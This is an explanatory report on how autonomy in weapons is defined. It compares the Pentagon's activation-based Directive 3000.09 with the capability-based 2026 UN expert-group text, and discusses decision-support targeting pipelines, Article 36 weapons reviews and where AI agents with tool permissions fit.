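# Activation-based definitions of autonomy and decision-support pipelines

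## Activation, the targeting cycle and decision support

Most official discussion starts by defining an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. Activation is the human act that puts a system into operation, and a definition that depends on what happens afterwards is activation-based. For example, two systems might run the same code, which searches drone video for armoured vehicles, scores each candidate against a stored profile and picks the one with the highest score. In the strike version, the software sends the coordinates to a munition, which flies there and explodes. In the approval version, the coordinates appear on a screen, an operator clicks "approve", and the same kind of munition flies to the same place.

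The strike version counts as autonomous, but the approval version does not, even if its operator has approved every target for a month without reading the screen. Much law and policy depends on that approval step. People dispute whether it should matter so much, for weapons and increasingly for AI systems that have nothing to do with war.

The US Patriot missile system comes close to being both a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon. It detects and selects targets, then leaves the operator to engage them in manual mode or engages them itself in "auto-fire" mode. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use the Patriot to argue that a system's configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine which class it belongs to, whatever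 its built-in properties. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the researcher Arthur Holland Michel observes that the target-recognition and planning tools that help humans decide could also perform the critical tasks in autonomous weapons.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call the process that leads to an attack the targeting cycle. Doctrines divide it differently. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six phases, while Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four. In a campaign to cut an enemy's fuel supply, for example, commanders first set that objective. During target development, analysts identify depots and tanker convoys, put them on a list and work out which weapon suits each. In the execution phase, a unit finds a depot and attacks it. Assessment then establishes whether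 the depot burned and whether it needs another strike. In real campaigns, the phases usually loop back and overlap, and sometimes happen at the same time.

An autonomous weapon operates only in the execution phase. Someone has already chosen a target profile, a general description of what the weapon may attack, and the weapon attacks a particular object when its sensors match that object to the profile. This doesn't require AI, which is why some people class landmines as autonomous weapons.

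Decision-support systems have uses throughout the targeting cycle. They are software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human who decides. Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting objectives is still mostly an aspiration, though wargaming software may shape strategy indirectly. Armed forces reportedly already use them in target development, where software can nominate a person for attack because their pattern of life resembles that of other suspects. Software can also track a target or identify an available weapon during execution, and help estimate the damage afterwards. A system that nominates people or objects for attack is called a target-generation system. Reports about a few of these, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel, did much to start the current debate.

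Force is used in the execution phase, but the decision to use it can take shape much earlier. An activation-based definition covers only the period between a weapon's activation and its strike. If software wrote an entire target list and pilots then bombed every address on it by hand, no autonomous weapon would be involved under this definition. The American six-phase cycle gives the commander's decision its own phase, after target development and before execution, so on paper a human decision separates the list from the attack. How much the commander can still change depends on the options left by the earlier steps.

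### Describing, predicting, recommending

Military decision-support software can describe, predict or recommend, and one product may do one or all of these. Given a vehicle on a drone feed, it might label the vehicle an armoured fighting vehicle (description), give an 85% chance that it is an enemy battle tank and a threat (prediction), or propose hitting it with long-range artillery (recommendation). The ICRC uses a similar example to show that military software is moving from labels towards forecasts and proposals. In civilian life, car navigation does all three when it shows a traffic jam, estimates the delay and proposes another road, while the driver still steers.

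Description also carries risk, because it can influence what an analyst looks at. If a filter flags twenty video clips out of a thousand, the analyst may never open the other 980. Blanchard and Bruun similarly argue that software that ranks targets affects what its users see in the first place.

A decision-support pipeline is a series of such systems with people in between, in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. Software flags a clip, an analyst confirms it, another program ranks the object, a third proposes a weapon and a commander signs. Holland Michel worries about products that combine several of these steps. Work that used to pass through many human judgements then arrives as one finished plan, which the person at the end can only approve or reject. The attraction is speed. Holland Michel cites an experiment published in 2003 in which a planning tool cut a planning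 process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Some of the lost hours must have been deliberation, though presumably not all.

In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) keep the word "support" because it is the common term. But they warn that it implies the software helps the human decision-maker, when in many cases the software seems to diminish the human's role.

### In, on and out of the loop

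People who debate human control usually refer to a loop, the repeated cycle of finding, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The operator of the approval version is in the loop. A supervisor with an abort button for the strike version would be on the loop, but would be out of it if the radio link were cut.

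*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories. "In the loop" roughly corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only what an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Russian V2U drone may be an example of "out of the loop". Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where it has no radio control.

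Activation-based definitions therefore separate weapons with a human "in the loop" from those with a human "on the loop". A weapon that a supervisor can abort is still autonomous if it needs no input from the supervisor to proceed.

In practice, companies and officials use these terms loosely. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each engagement, which would put the operator in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a US defence official who described the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive has a category for weapons that need no operator after activation.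 The official's statement makes sense only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop, and almost any weapon would meet that definition.

### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as browsers, code and other programs. The language model in a typical agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a program and supplies its inputs, such as a request to search a mailbox for unpaid invoices. Ordinary software around the model runs the program and returns the result, which the model reads before it writes the next call. This repeats until the agent achieves its goal, runs out of time or money, or reaches a step that needs permission.

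The difference between the two targeting systems also appears in civilian agents, through their permissions. Whoever sets up an agent can let some tool calls run immediately and make others wait for a human. An agent that handles invoices might search the mailbox freely but need a person to click before it pays anyone. If the click is no longer required, the agent makes payments instead of proposing them, even though its model, tools and goal are unchanged. Agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job. An agent's tool chain is the set of linked tools, sub-agents and permissions through which it acts.

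Military planners have begun to borrow the idea. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan, test and carry out actions over several steps and offer courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall under the definitions the Pentagon wrote for weapons.

### What a definition decides

A legal definition determines which systems must be reviewed, restricted or reported. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) generally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it before fielding. Exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to operate autonomously, and certain supervised defences against incoming attacks.

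The strike version would need approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others. The approval version would go through the ordinary channels, with a document on file recording why it needed no senior review. If a company sold only the target-picking software, the directive would probably not apply, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive may soon change, since the White House announced in June that President Trump had ordered an updated version (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

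The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support also matters in international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is less clear whether it covers decision support, although the ICRC has argued that states should review software that they build into weapon platforms or that influences how they use weapons. The distinction would matter more under an outright ban. The United Nations' New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but international forums have no agreed definition of them, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out.

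The approval version is still subject to the law. States agree that decision support, like autonomous weapons, must comply with international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in armed conflict. The definition determines which systems receive additional scrutiny, and it has also influenced which ones get attention. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that the debate has dealt little with decision support compared with autonomous weapons.

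### The competing answers

Under an activation-based definition, a system is autonomous if it selects and acts without human intervention after someone has switched it on. A capability-based definition depends on what the system can do without human intervention, regardless of what its makers designed it for or how its users run it. Others hold that autonomy is spread along the decision chain, so that machines can determine an outcome over several steps even though no step acts alone. This report calls this diffuse autonomy. An influence-based definition depends on how far a system's output determines the final decision, even if a human makes it.

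Defining autonomy by activation puts the two targeting systems in different categories. Defining it by capability may well put them in the same one, if removing one approval screen is all it takes to turn one system into the other. Someone who thinks autonomy is spread along the chain would ask who wrote the target profile and what else fed the screen before looking at the operator's click. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly describe agency as distributed between humans and machines. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, even proposes that the Pentagon treat the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in itself. If autonomy is defined by influence, the classification depends on what the operator does with the recommendations.

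The dispute involves three questions, the most practical of which is whether the definitions classify real systems sensibly. A definition is too narrow if it excludes a pipeline in which software picks nearly every target, and too broad if it includes a map with a route marked on it.

Another question is whether the operator who approves a system's recommendations changes the outcome. Part of the evidence is the reversal rate, the share of recommendations that the operator changes or rejects. An operator who rejects one target in five is clearly affecting the outcome. If the rate is one in a thousand, it cannot by itself show whether the software is excellent or the operator has automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

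Somebody launches a missile at a known moment, but activation may not be a single event when the system is an agent. Suppose a user gives an agent a task on Monday, the agent sets up a sub-agent to watch for a certain email, and the email arrives on Thursday and triggers a payment. The activation could be the user's request on Monday, the permission somebody granted to the payment tool months earlier, or the arrival of the email, which involved no decision by the user.

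## The case for drawing the line at activation

Activation is easier to identify for a weapon than for an agent, because somebody usually launches the weapon or switches it on at a known moment. The best-known activation-based definition is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC's shorter wording, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons that "select and engage […] one or more targets without human intervention".

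### The wording

The directive does not define "activated", and for some weapons activation comes long before any shot. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 to protect American warships, searches for incoming threats, evaluates them, fires and checks whether it hit, all without operator input during the engagement. A crew might activate such a gun by switching it to automatic in the morning, and it might not fire until evening. The definition does not limit the time in between, but another paragraph of the directive does. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get more input from an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time.

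The glossary does define target selection, and the department changed that definition in 2023. Selection used to mean the "determination" that forces are to engage a particular target or group, and now means the "identification" of a target or group for engagement. A determination sounds like a decision, whereas software might identify a truck just by labelling it. But labelling a truck doesn't identify it "for engagement". The approval version of the drone software puts a vehicle's coordinates forward for a strike, so it arguably does select its target under the 2023 wording. It still falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system because it doesn't also engage the target.

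The directive also doesn't define "engage". It covers lethal and non-lethal force, both kinetic and non-kinetic, so jamming a radar could count as engaging it, as could blowing it up.

The word "further" means that nothing people do before activation stops a weapon from being autonomous. An officer may spend a week on the target profile and an hour choosing the search area, but the weapon is still autonomous if it needs no more human input after activation. The ICRC's wording does not include "further", but it would cover almost no weapons if launching one counted as intervention.

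In 2023 the department also dropped the word "human" before "operator", a change that Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed. The glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the change doesn't let a second program take the operator's place.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", including with semi-autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. People sometimes misread the directive as a ban on autonomous weapons or a rule that a human must approve every attack. When senior officials review an autonomous weapon, they check matters such as the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test results and the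 legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this process in urgent cases. A weapon that meets the definition of autonomous therefore faces scrutiny but may still go into service.

### Semi-autonomous weapons and the scattered tanks

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. The approval version is semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon system. Operator-supervised weapons are classed as autonomous.

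The Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with an autonomous mode that nobody plans to use could fit both definitions. The department deals with part of this overlap by requiring senior review for weapons that have both kinds of mode. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons still depends on whether anyone intends a mode to work autonomously. Anduril's Altius, for example, can reportedly run a whole mission but leaves the final decision to an operator, so whether it is exempt may depend on that intention. A commander who later wants to use such a weapon autonomously has to get approval first.

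Some homing missiles lock on to a target with their own seeker after launch, when the operator may no longer be able to correct them. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the operator's tactics maximise the probability that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. The same missile, running the same software, meets this condition when fired at a lone warship in open sea but not when fired towards a crowded harbour.

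The phrase "specific target group" appeared in 2012 without a definition. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla, and excludes general classes and types. An operator can therefore select the tanks near a certain bridge, but not any tank of a given model.

In Just Security, Noah Tan tests this with the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation seems to qualify as a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

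If the commander selected those particular vehicles, the selection arguably still applies when the ten tanks hide in different places, but the drones would need some way to tell them from other tanks. Distance makes this hard. A tank that averages 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, which leaves a circle of more than 300 square kilometres to search. A drone that recognises only the model can't distinguish a tank from the formation from one in a neighbouring battalion. In practice it is looking for any tank of that type in the area, which the glossary excludes.

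Tan thinks that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the drones stayed inside the area the brigade had sent them to. Tan is also unsure whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones then broke the law of armed conflict. The rule on time and area gives a partial answer. If the commander meant to hit a formation in one valley within half an hour, the drones should call off the attack or ask for instructions, and if the enemy is jamming the radio they can only call it off. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that no authorised human had selected. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version omits this requirement.

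The example is awkward for the directive because the swarm may change class in mid-flight while its software and orders stay the same. It is a weaker objection to drawing the line at activation, because the problem arises from the vague term "specific target group". The department could define that term more tightly, for instance by requiring the drones to keep the selected vehicles in view from launch to strike. That would rule out some useful attacks, and a commander might well object.

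### What "select" can mean

Sari thinks the difficulty with "select" goes deeper than the glossary. In military doctrine, staff select targets gradually, applying one set of criteria after another to a pool of candidates until somebody approves a few for attack. Suppose there are 400 vehicles in an area. The rules for the operation leave 60 that forces may attack, the commander's priorities reduce these to nine rocket launchers, and a drone finds and destroys one of them. People did all of the narrowing except the last step, from nine launchers to one.

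Whether a drone selected its target depends on what counts as selection. If selection covers the whole process, including the human choice of a category, then even a fully autonomous weapon never selects entirely by itself. A narrower reading counts only the last step, when the machine finds a specific object that matches the category. Sari points out that selection is fully automated on this reading only because the definition ignores what the humans contributed.

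The inclusive reading describes targeting better, but it makes a poor legal test. A government could argue that its weapons never select without human intervention because an officer always writes the profile, and the definition would then cover hardly anything. The narrow reading keeps the strike version inside the definition, so defenders of the activation line need that reading. Sari would rather emphasise the division of labour between operator and system than the words that join "identify", "select" and "engage" in the text under negotiation at the United Nations.

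The choice has legal consequences because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An operator who has picked out a specific building can verify it before launch, but one who sends a weapon to search for rocket launchers doesn't yet know which object it will hit. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must still complete the verification before launching, and that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine.

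Sari disagrees about the timing, and divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and identifying the individual object. Since the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, it can't be complete until somebody or something has identified that target, which happens after activation. The operator's judgement on whether civilian harm would be excessive has the same problem, because it presupposes a verified target. If Sari is right, some of the work that the law requires before an attack passes to the machine at activation. Activation would then be legally significant, but a careful launch decision would not be enough to meet all the law's requirements.

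### The arguments for the line

The best argument for an activation-based definition starts from what the operator can see. In the approval version, a particular vehicle is on the screen, and an operator who looks may notice that the "armoured vehicle" is a tractor, or that children are standing next to it. In the strike version, nobody sees the vehicle before the munition hits it, so even a careful operator has no opportunity to notice these things.

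Errors therefore harm people in different ways. In their comparison for the Stockholm institute, Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the direct risk of autonomous weapons from the indirect risk of decision support. Suppose the drone software wrongly picks ten objects out of every hundred. All ten mistakes lead to attacks in the strike version, but only five do in the approval version if the operator catches half of them.

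But if the operator catches none, the number stays at ten and the two versions do equal harm. So the argument assumes that human review usually catches something. Automation bias is a reason to doubt this, and how much operators catch is an empirical question that a definition can't settle. A defender can reply that the law often requires people to create an opportunity to prevent harm. For example, drivers must stop at a level crossing even though some won't look for the train.

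Drawing the line at activation also makes a weapon's classification easier to check. An engineer can examine a weapon to find out whether it has a mode in which it fires at targets no operator has selected. The directive has a flow chart of yes-or-no questions for this, and a decision to exempt a weapon from senior review should leave a written record. To measure how far a recommendation influenced an operator, an inspector would need records of many decisions and an estimate of what the operator would have done without the software.

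This advantage is smaller than it first seems. The engineer can see what a weapon can do, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what people intend. Outsiders can check even less. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions. Both sides could accept the Pentagon's definition and still disagree, because they lack access to evidence of how the drone was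 operating that day.

Supporters also value a definition that doesn't depend on any particular technology. The American text doesn't refer to AI. It covers the Phalanx and arguably the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, after a decade in which machine learning had transformed image recognition, its news service reported that the core was unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). A definition based on "AI" would have needed rewriting several times, and a developer could have avoided it by using older methods. The directive's scope is less neutral, however, because it excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities by name, whether or not they act without further intervention.

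Drawing the line at activation also helps identify who is responsible. If a weapon counts as autonomous from the moment of activation, someone must have activated it, and the directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon is answerable for the targets they select. This fits how armed forces already assign blame. A defence official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

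A named person is useful to a court, but that person may not have controlled the outcome. In the case of the scattered tanks, a commander might be formally responsible for an attack they neither foresaw nor wanted. Defenders might say that the prospect of blame makes commanders more careful about when they activate such weapons. That is plausible, but it works only if commanders can roughly predict what the weapon will do.

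The last argument is that a wider definition would cover too many systems. Machines influence every modern attack. A radar operator sees processed signals, a pilot follows a computed route, and a staff officer chooses between options that a spreadsheet has sorted by cost. If influence on a strike made a system autonomous, even a weather forecast could qualify. Under the American directive, an autonomous weapon can need six signatures from senior officials over its life. If officials had to give the same attention to each map update, they would soon stop reading what they signed, and the few dangerous systems would get less scrutiny than they do now.

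This argument is persuasive against a definition that covers all influence, but less so against one only moderately wider than the activation-based definition, which could include a program that nominates people for attack and still exclude a weather map. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), would count as an autonomous weapon any "agent", whether a munition or the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. By "agent" they mean anything that acts in this way, not only civilian AI agents that call tools.

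Their proposal counts more of the surrounding system as part of the weapon but keeps the line at activation. It would cover software that picks a target and sends a drone to it without asking anyone, but still not software that picks a target and then waits for a click. At one point they write that the directive would reach any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include the map, but their actual definition is narrower and easier to defend.

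### Rules for decision support

People who accept all these arguments can still think that decision support is dangerous. They usually hold that it needs its own rules, suited to the ways it goes wrong. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in the US Congress, where witnesses' concerns extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets. They said that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, since AI that identifies and recommends targets also shortens the time in which anyone can intervene.

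Extending the rules on autonomous weapons to decision support would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny by adding an approval button, but it might delay any treaty on the weapons themselves. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition, and including a much larger class of software would give them more to disagree about.

Separate rules for decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could suit each better. For a recommendation system, useful requirements might include a minimum review time, a display of the evidence behind each recommendation, and a record of the recommendations operators reject. None of these would help with a munition already in the air. The disadvantage is that some products fall into both categories. The Patriot would move from one set of rules to the other whenever its crew changed mode, and a manufacturer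 might design for whichever set was less strict.

A government might instead write one set of rules for all AI used in targeting. That would avoid arguments about how to classify each product, but the rules would probably be vague, because a requirement that suits both a list of suspects and a ship's gun can't be very detailed.

American policy is moving in more than one of these directions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 and a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems. It also requires every AI technology that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. This requirement would apply to a target-ranking program whether or not it counts as autonomous.

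A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) includes review provisions that cover both autonomous weapons and "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities". It would make the Secretary responsible for levels of human judgement in both, with some exemptions. Operators would also have to keep a means of deactivating deployed systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. For a munition, that could mean an abort command. Decision-support software is easy to switch off, but people may still be working through a list that includes its earlier recommendations.

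The line also matters in contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If such a safeguard uses the directive's definition, it stops a model from selecting and striking targets without an operator but still lets it recommend targets to one, so a company that objects to both uses would need to exclude the second separately.

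### Do weapons reviews cover decision support?

The legal dispute over decision support is mainly about Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and how much software counts as a new "weapon, means or method of warfare".

On the narrower view, decision support isn't a weapon because it applies no force, so it needs an Article 36 review no more than binoculars do. Sari's analysis partly supports this view because it treats autonomous weapons as weapons in law on the ground that they engage targets with force, and it distinguishes decision support from them. On the broader view, "means or method" must cover more than "weapon". An army that used to attack ten targets a day and now attacks a hundred because software writes the list has arguably adopted a new method, even if it uses the same bombs. The ICRC's position falls between the two, covering software that influences how forces use their weapons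 but not a program that only orders fuel.

In practice, it is hard to decide what reviewers would examine. They have to determine whether using the new item would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a bomb, they can study its accuracy and its effects on people. But the lawfulness of a recommendation depends on who reads it, how much time they have and what else they know, and a later software update may change the recommendations. A single review before purchase would miss much of this. Repeated reviews would catch more, but many armed forces may not have the resources for them.

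The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire or modify either an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, so the line at activation affects who gives senior approval but not whether a legal review is required. A product can fall outside the directive's review requirement if it is found not to be a weapon system. Only the 2023 version states this exclusion explicitly. For a company that sells target-ranking software, the exclusion probably matters more than the definition of autonomy.

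### The missing revision

President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The earlier revision had taken more than ten years. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards a more cautious policy, although both also call for faster adoption of AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, three months after the deadline.

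The memorandum gives little indication of what an update would contain. It calls for a directive that respects the chain of command and keeps up with AI capabilities, but neither the memorandum nor the 2023 directive mentions AI agents. Tan wants the Pentagon to say where "agentic warfare" belongs, and notes that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms more than in any one weapon.

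For now, the answer depends largely on the directive's exclusions. Suppose a military agent searches an enemy network for a server that controls air defences, picks one and disables it, with no human input after an officer starts it. The agent has selected and engaged a target without further intervention, but the directive doesn't apply because it excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. If the same agent sent a drone to bomb the server, it could well count as part of an autonomous weapon system, and three senior officials would have to approve that system before development.

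## Defining autonomy by capability: the 2026 United Nations text

While the Pentagon's revision is overdue, diplomats in Geneva have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on activation. They met as the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. It decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text.

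### From "after activation" to "is capable of"

In July 2024 the draft still referred to what a weapon does "after activation", but that phrase was gone by December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology. This combination had to be able to identify a target, select it and engage it, all "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks".

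The test is now whether a person takes part in identifying, selecting or engaging the target, rather than when somebody switched the weapon on. To meet the definition, the weapon must do all three by itself. An earlier version had made identification an alternative rather than a requirement, and Norway called the change a big concession, according to the transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If an analyst identifies every vehicle in a valley and a drone then chooses one and destroys it, a government could now argue that the drone falls outside the definition because a human did the identifying.

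Without activation in the definition, the draft also needed another way to discount what people do before an attack, such as writing a target profile. A separate rule in the December draft did this by keeping a system in the class even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

The June 2026 version added an exception to that rule. It excludes a system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Norway considered this a marked step back. The main clause was changing too. Sari quotes a 2026 version in which "functionally integrated" describes the components instead of the whole combination, and the weapon acts "without intervention by a human operating the system".

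The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25, which describes the weapons, now uses "is capable of" instead of "can". The Chair attached an explanation to the new wording, although the two mean nearly the same in ordinary English.

### The Chair's readings

Shortly before the adoption, the Chair put several understandings of paragraph 25 on record. They appear in an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record and is more reliable for their general meaning than for their exact wording.

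According to the Chair, "is capable of" applies to everything that follows it, including how the system engages a target. Neither the purpose the system was designed for nor its primary function makes a difference. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but did not adopt them.

Defining autonomy by capability departs further from the Pentagon's directive than dropping activation does. The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on what users intend, and the main clause of the Geneva text has no such test. A Patriot battery is capable of firing by itself even if its crew has never used the automatic mode, and so is an Altius drone, regardless of what its maker says about operators.

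The Chair also explained that, for the exception to apply, a "specific group of targets" must be one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category or class of targets does not qualify, because the system decides which objects within it to attack. As under the Pentagon's glossary, "any tank in the district" would not be specific enough, so a weapon sent with that order still falls under the definition.

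Pakistan had pressed for this clarification. Its delegate argued that, in practice, armed forces define groups of targets by their characteristics, and that if such a group counted as specific, the exception would cancel the rule. Pakistan was most worried about a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time. The ICRC wanted to change the wording to "group of specific targets", which several states supported. The Chair kept "specific group of targets", having argued earlier in the week that under the other order, each member of the group would count as an individual target.

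So the protection against a very wide exception depends partly on an oral explanation. If a government later called "enemy tanks" a specific group, the Chair's statement would contradict it, but the paragraph itself would be less clear. Like the Pentagon's example, the Chair's example of a particular formation doesn't address what happens when the tanks scatter.

### Why the purpose of the design doesn't count

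India and Israel wanted "designed to" in the main clause. Israel's delegate argued that definitions of weapons are based on design because design reflects the intended use, and that states had already accepted such language in the convention's protocols.

Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, shows the difficulty. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. A white phosphorus shell designed to make smoke can fall outside it, although it may burn people just as badly. India's delegate acknowledged that the phrase had caused disputes but thought that "designed to", without "primarily", would be safer. The Chair was reluctant to use either.

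Norway objected that design intent is hard to prove, noting that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that armed forces can use for different purposes. Switzerland warned that the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. The manufacturer usually states that purpose, and could describe an autonomous mode as a feature for testing. Capability is easier to examine, at least for someone with access to the weapon. A later United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria, which attended as an observer, supported the focus on capacity as clear and technologically neutral.

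Other states wanted to use the word "lethal" to narrow the text. Russia proposed covering only systems that kill a person. Norway noted that nobody could then classify a weapon until someone had used it and checked whether it had killed anyone. The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force", which avoids that problem because force can be lethal even when everyone survives. But this wording might leave out a drone that hunts unoccupied radar stations, even though the same drone could hit a station with a crew inside. The drafts instead provided that a system stays in the class even if its users only damage objects or injure people.

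China proposed deleting the rule on target parameters because it feared the rule would cover ordinary missiles. The exception already excludes many of these, since a missile launcher's crew normally picks the ship or building to hit. Deleting the rule would have done more harm than keeping it, because states could then have treated a target profile as human intervention. The Phalanx gun better supports the objection that the text is too broad. Its crew doesn't choose each missile the gun shoots down, so the gun appears to meet the definition, although Norway's delegate said that such guns raise no particular concerns about human control.

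South Africa proposed that the definition require a weapon to "positively identify" its target. This was meant to make identification more certain, but it would have excluded unreliable weapons from the rules. A drone that often mistakes tractors for tanks can't positively identify anything, so the rules wouldn't have applied to it. Norway made this objection, which applies to any capability-based definition that sets a standard of quality. The definition should cover systems that work badly, because the rules that follow can set the quality standard.

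Supporters of a broad text also argued that it has few drawbacks. Pakistan stressed that paragraph 25 is a characterisation and prohibits nothing by itself. Norway added that states can narrow a class later more easily than they can widen it. The rest of the rolling text supports this. The December version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it set out measures such as limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, which a ship's gun could easily meet.

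The argument would be weaker if states later attached heavier duties to the same class, which may be why some of them resisted. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the Chair had also removed a paragraph that day because some delegations rejected "shall", while using "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph's content on manufacturing.

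### What changes without activation

Dropping activation helps with systems that have no clear starting point. Suppose an army runs a network of sensors and drones for a year, adding new drones every week and regularly updating the software. It would be hard to say who activated the network, or when. The network still meets the main clause of the Geneva wording if it can find, choose and destroy a truck without anyone taking part.

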